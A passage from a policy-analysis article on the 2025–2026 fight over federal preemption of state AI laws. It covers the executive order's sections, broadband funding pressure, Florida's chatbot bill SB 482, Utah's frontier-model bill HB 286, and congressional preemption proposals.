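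The BEAD notice was also late. In June Arielle Roth, who runs the Commerce agency in charge of BEAD, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on it, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the agency opened some of the leftover money to new construction but put off guidance on other uses. It is unclear whether any other agency has required a state to promise not to enforce an AI law.

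Section 6 required the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman had to start within 90 days of Commerce publishing its list, and without a list that deadline never began to run.

Under Section 7, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC proposed a statement on July 1, nearly four months late, and took public comments until July 31. It argued that a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. A state law that requires such steering would then conflict with federal law and be preempted.

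The digital rights group EFF (2026) answered that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the proposal is guidance rather than a binding rule. The FTC objects to undisclosed steering, so a company could often obey both the FTC and the state by telling customers what it had done, which further weakens the preemption theory.

Section 8 required Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to recommend a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. They delivered four pages of priorities in March 2026. Congress had not passed such a law by December, and Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Any preemption law in the next Congress will therefore need Democratic support.

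### The child safety exception

Section 8(b) bars "the legislative recommendation" from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no such exception, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law, and Commerce could list it as onerous and hold back broadband money because of it.

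The exception reassured some Republicans more than its wording supports. Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of Utah's senate, said it "seriously decreases my concerns" (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations*). He thought Trump was aiming at California, Colorado and New York, which wanted to regulate the models themselves. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's house, called the order "an overreaching act" that threatened state funding without offering a federal standard.

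Cullimore may have been right about Trump's priorities, since the administration chose Colorado for its first known court challenge. But he was relying on the administration's restraint rather than a legal protection, and in 2026 the White House objected to an AI bill in Utah.

### Whether an order can preempt state law

DeSantis said in Jupiter that "an executive order can't block the states." He argued that only Congress could do that, using its powers under Article I of the Constitution (Costeines, 2025, *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order*).

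He was right that the order by itself does not displace state laws. The closest precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which Ted Cruz argued for Texas. President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply with an international court's judgment, and the Supreme Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's procedural rules without authority from Congress.

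Trump's order tells federal officials to use lawsuits, grants and agency statements against state AI laws, so it does not depend on a power to cancel them. Each of these methods needs its own legal basis. For lawsuits, the order first suggests the dormant Commerce Clause, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not control business beyond its borders in this way. The Court held that no general rule forbids laws with such effects if they don't discriminate against other states, and it let the ban stand.

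A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike is in a similar position. Developers may choose to follow it nationwide, but pork producers faced much the same choice. The government could still make two arguments against such a law. Most of the justices accepted that courts may strike down excessively burdensome laws, and they did not approve of states directly regulating sales that take place entirely elsewhere. An expensive rule about how companies train models would be more vulnerable to these arguments than a rule that a chatbot must identify itself to customers in Utah.

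DeSantis expected Florida to win any such lawsuit because it would be acting within its "10th Amendment rights". The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, but it is a weak defense for a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Florida's better argument is that its rules would apply equally to every company and protect people in Florida, since such laws are more likely to survive under *Pork Producers*.

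### Money as pressure

The federal government may attach conditions to its grants, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, but said that conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's money for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, because no state could realistically refuse the conditions.

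The coercion argument would probably not help states much. Divided equally among the 56 states and territories in BEAD, $21 billion comes to a one-time payment of $375 million each, while Medicaid accounted for over a tenth of the average state's yearly spending. States have a better argument about authority, because an agency generally can't add a major condition that Congress did not authorize. Congress set the terms of BEAD in 2021, and as Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told Roth in June, it "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

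The order addresses this objection in advance by requiring the BEAD notice to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects. Roth likewise spoke of a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI. The connection seems weak for most of the laws that Republican governors were defending. For example, Arkansas's protection against AI copies of people's voices has no obvious effect on whether a rural house gets internet access.

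Even a condition that would lose in court can put pressure on a state, because the state must do without the money while it sues. Roth's agency postponed its guidance in March, citing the volume of comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance at the end of September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). They included Republicans from Louisiana and Maine, so the delay was affecting states whatever their AI laws. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to the dispute over AI.

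A separate fight in California suggests how such pressure can work. To receive a $1.42 billion BEAD grant, the state had to accept terms that would stop it from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). California took the money but disputed the terms, saying it still wanted to enforce its rules, including its rule against internet providers favoring some traffic over other traffic (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Those terms did not concern AI laws, but a state that wanted both its AI laws and its leftover broadband money could face the same choice.

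## Florida and Utah after the order, 2026

In early 2026 the White House opposed AI bills in Florida and Utah, both states with Republican governors and legislatures. DeSantis had proposed Florida's bill, and a Republican legislator sponsored Utah's. Neither bill had passed, so the administration had no law to challenge in court and contacted Republican legislators instead. Neither bill appears to have become law.

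### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis announced his "AI Bill of Rights" on December 4, 2025, a week before Trump signed the December order. Tom Leek, a Republican, sponsored it in the Florida Senate as SB 482.

The best-known part of the bill dealt with companion chatbots. A company would have needed a parent's consent before its chatbot could talk to a minor, and the chatbot would have had to remind users that it was not human. Some reports called this a ban on companion chatbots for minors, which leaves out parental consent. The rules did not cover theme parks, teaching tools in schools or software used mainly by businesses, according to Caputo's *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* (2026).

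Companies would have had 45 days to correct a violation. After that, or immediately if the attorney general considered the violation serious enough, they could have faced fines of $50,000. A company that recklessly let a minor use a companion chatbot without consent could also have owed that child up to $10,000. In practice, companies would have needed some way to tell which users were minors, although the word "recklessly" would have given some protection to those that made honest mistakes.

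The bill would also have let parents opt their children out of AI tools in schools. It would have barred elementary schools from giving pupils access to AI except under staff supervision, to translate for children learning English, or to help children with disabilities.

The Florida Senate passed SB 482 by 35 votes to 2 on March 4, with Republicans Erin Grall and Don Gaetz voting against it. But Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the House, had no plans to bring the bill to a vote, and it died there on March 13.

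DeSantis tried again in a special session that opened on April 28. About an hour before it began, he released a video that called technology billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Within minutes of opening the session, Perez announced that the House would consider only a new congressional map, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. The Senate passed the AI bill again that day anyway. Only Grall voted against it. She thought it was too weak, in part because it lacked a private right to sue, according to Route Fifty's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills*.

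### Why the Florida House refused

Perez told House members in April that nobody had filed a House version of the bill. That explains little, because a speaker who wanted the bill could easily have found someone to file it.

He mainly argued that AI regulation should come from Washington. In March he said the White House and the Florida House were "on the same page". In a television interview before the special session, he argued that neither Trump's order nor the proposed federal legislation called for states to produce "50 different proposals", according to WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026).

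This argument doesn't fit SB 482 very well. Perez was waiting for a federal law, but the December order made an exception for child safety, so the law Trump planned should have left Florida free to regulate children's chatbots. The rules for public schools arguably fell under the order's exception for a state's own use of AI. Perez could still have answered that Congress might pass national child safety rules and make Florida's unnecessary.

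Perez also had a long-running feud with DeSantis. For years the House had given the governor almost everything he wanted, but under Perez it often refused. On the day he blocked the AI bill, Perez also blocked DeSantis's proposal to widen exemptions from school vaccination, which had nothing to do with Trump's AI policy. This suggests that DeSantis's AI bill would have struggled in the House even without the December order. But Perez was also uncomfortable with loosening vaccination requirements that had worked for decades, so his opposition to the vaccine proposal does not prove a grudge.

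White House officials had also contacted Perez to discourage the AI bill, WLRN reported. Other Florida Republicans also had reasons to distance themselves from DeSantis on AI. In March, one of the country's leading pro-AI political action committees gave $5 million to Byron Donalds, the Republican favored to succeed DeSantis as governor. These influences are hard to separate, but deference to Trump at least allowed Perez to reject the governor's bill without arguing that it was bad policy.

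Perez accepted that Florida would have to act if Congress failed to, and he expected his successor, Sam Garrison, to take up the issue. Congress had passed nothing by November 17, when Garrison gave his first speech as speaker. He urged the House, which had deferred to Washington for two years, to show urgency about AI, according to Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026), in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*.

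Garrison is also a Republican, and Trump was still president, so the change suggests that the earlier refusal depended partly on Perez himself. But Garrison had also seen Congress go months longer without acting.

It is less clear whether Garrison wants the bill DeSantis proposed. Garrison warned about AI systems that improve themselves too quickly for people to understand or control, and he created a committee on advanced technology, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). Parental consent for chatbots would do little to reduce that danger. DeSantis must leave office in January because of term limits, so a later governor would have to sign any bill the House passes in 2027.

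Florida could still use existing criminal law in the meantime. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general and a DeSantis appointee, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that the company's chatbot may have interacted with the suspected gunman. He did not need SB 482 to do this, but existing criminal law is a poor substitute for rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

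### Utah's HB 286

Utah's bill, HB 286, would have regulated large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, the Republican state representative who had called the December order an overreach. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), developers would have had to:

- assess catastrophic risks and harms to children
- publish plans for public safety and child protection on their websites
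- report safety incidents to Utah's AI policy office

The bill would have imposed civil penalties on companies that failed to comply and protected employees who reported safety concerns. Fiefia said he wrote it in response to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's family sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him.

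A Utah House committee approved HB 286 in late January. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah a memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the measure and calling it "an unfixable bill". The memo gave no legal justification, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order*. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Utah Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain what they were.

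Cox responded later that month at a governors' summit in Washington. He said he would get involved if companies were "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", which he distinguished from developing a model to compete with China. He predicted that the Supreme Court would support him, and he may be right about sexual content. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. But that case has little bearing on HB 286, which mainly required companies to assess risks and publish plans.

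The bill stalled in the Utah House at the beginning of February, more than a week before the date on the memo. KUER concluded from the stall that the memo seemed to have worked, but the timing doesn't show that the memo caused the delay. The White House may have objected privately earlier, or House leaders may have had their own doubts. The memo probably made the bill harder to revive. Fiefia took it as an invitation to keep talking.

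The administration's pressure may have affected Republicans more than Democrats. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, told Roll Call that Texas lawmakers wanted to "pause and wait and see" what happened with the December order. In Colorado, where Democrats control the legislature, the head of the state chamber of commerce had seen little attention paid to the order. The comparison is rough, since the Texas legislature was not due to meet in 2026 anyway.

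### Did the memo break a promise?

An opinion article in Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, accused the White House of breaking a promise. David Sacks had assured critics that the administration would not use the order against child safety laws.

The order's child safety exception covers only the recommendation to Congress, so the memo did not violate the order itself. The memo also did not threaten a lawsuit or a loss of funding. HB 286 was only partly a child safety bill, because its rules on catastrophic risks would have applied even to a model that no child used.

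The word "unfixable" is harder to defend, because the White House could have asked Fiefia to remove the rules on catastrophic risks and keep the child protection plans. Instead it rejected the whole bill. So the critics have a good case that the memo went against the spirit of Sacks's assurance, even though it was consistent with the order's wording.

The Deseret News article also cited a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that supports tighter AI rules. More than 70 percent of Utah voters wanted AI companies held seriously liable if their systems caused major damage to infrastructure or helped someone do serious harm. That is evidence that Utah voters want AI companies to be accountable, but the question was about liability after a disaster, while HB 286 mainly required companies to publish information beforehand.

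### HB 286 and Cox's own distinction

HB 286 fell partly on each side of the distinction Cox had drawn in December between building AI and selling it to the public. The child protection plans mostly concerned products that children use, which Cox wanted states to regulate. The catastrophic risk assessments were closer to regulating development, because a developer would have to examine the model itself, regardless of which products later used it.

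Cox could have defended HB 286 as a transparency measure, since it did not tell developers how to train their models. But his example of sexualized chatbots was a better argument for a bill like Florida's. His other remarks at the summit were closer to an argument for HB 286. He wanted to regulate AI to make sure that companies "don't destroy humankind", according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026). This suggests that he accepted some rules on catastrophic risk, though he did not say whether states or Congress should write them.

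### A three-year preemption proposal

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The bill would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people and companies use or deploy the models.

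Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft contained federal rules to replace the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations of the safety requirements could have cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce some of these standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

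The draft would have displaced California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Utah's HB 286 closely resembled those laws, so the state probably could not have enforced most of it. Florida's SB 482 would have been much more likely to survive, because it regulated who could use chatbots and how companies presented them.

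The draft therefore divided power between the federal government and the states in nearly the same way as Cox had. It also addressed one of the Republican governors' complaints from June 2025, that Congress wanted to suspend state laws before writing any rules of its own.

AI safety groups still opposed the bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that it would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers. The three-year limit weakens this objection somewhat, since states would eventually have regained their powers. But three years is a long time in AI, and a state that discovered a new danger in how developers train models would have had to wait for Congress to act.

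A week later DeSantis warned against an "amnesty for Big Tech". He was responding to reports that the White House had met with congressional allies about reviving a law to override state AI rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. He objected to preemption without a broader set of federal rules. That fairly describes the 2025 moratorium, but it applies much less well to Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which imposed duties on the largest developers.

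In September, when Trump posted that he was the only "guardrail" AI needed, DeSantis still wanted other controls, according to *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers* (Turner, 2026).

### The governors' association principles

Cox took a more cooperative approach, helping lead a National Governors Association council on AI with fellow Republican Mike Braun of Indiana and Democrats Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina. Moore, the association's chair, had announced a bipartisan governors' group on AI in October because of federal inaction, according to ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026).

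The council published its principles on November 22 to guide the next Congress and make state AI rules more consistent, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). Under the principles, the federal government would handle national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. States would govern how people and organizations use AI within the states' areas of responsibility, and would keep the flexibility to protect their residents.

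The governors also wanted help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts and regularly reviewed safeguards based on credible evidence. They asked for rules that don't conflict with or duplicate one another, or favor large companies over small ones. The plan included independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

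These principles go further toward a national standard than the June 2025 letter, in which Republican governors asked Congress to leave state laws alone. The principles give the federal government a clear role in regulating development. Braun had not signed the letter, so his part in the council shows support for state AI rules extended beyond the seventeen Republicans who had.

The principles' division of roles does not settle which government should be responsible for a state bill like HB 286, which deals with both national risks and the safety of local children. It is also unclear what the governors think states should do about the risks of development if Congress never acts. They did ask Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to work with states on national standards.

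### Preemption in Congress in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan, was the leading House bill on preemption and had not passed by early December. Its original text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reports. It protected state laws on minors, rules for people and companies that use AI, generally applicable laws, and states' own purchases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

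Under that text, SB 482 would probably have survived. A new version of HB 286 might have kept its child protection plans but lost its rules on catastrophic risks and its incident reports.

On November 19, Trahan published a revised plan that would change this result. The plan uses "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. Utah could then enforce a frontier safety law stricter than the federal one.

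Somebody would still have to decide which laws are stricter, and that is not always obvious. For example, a state might require companies to report fewer kinds of incidents than federal law does, but to report them sooner. A court could reasonably call that law either stricter or weaker than the federal one.

A federal minimum would also not give companies the single national standard that Trump and Cruz had wanted since 2025, because developers could still face stricter rules in California than in Texas. Trump can also veto whatever the new Democratic majorities pass. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites his veto power as a reason to expect that only a bill with light regulation could become law.

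The two sides could still compromise on a bill that, for example, combines federal rules for frontier developers with narrow preemption and strong protection for state child safety laws. Such a bill would be close to what Cox and the other governors on the council proposed. It would be harder to reconcile with DeSantis's broader defense of state power, although his own chatbot rules would probably still be allowed.
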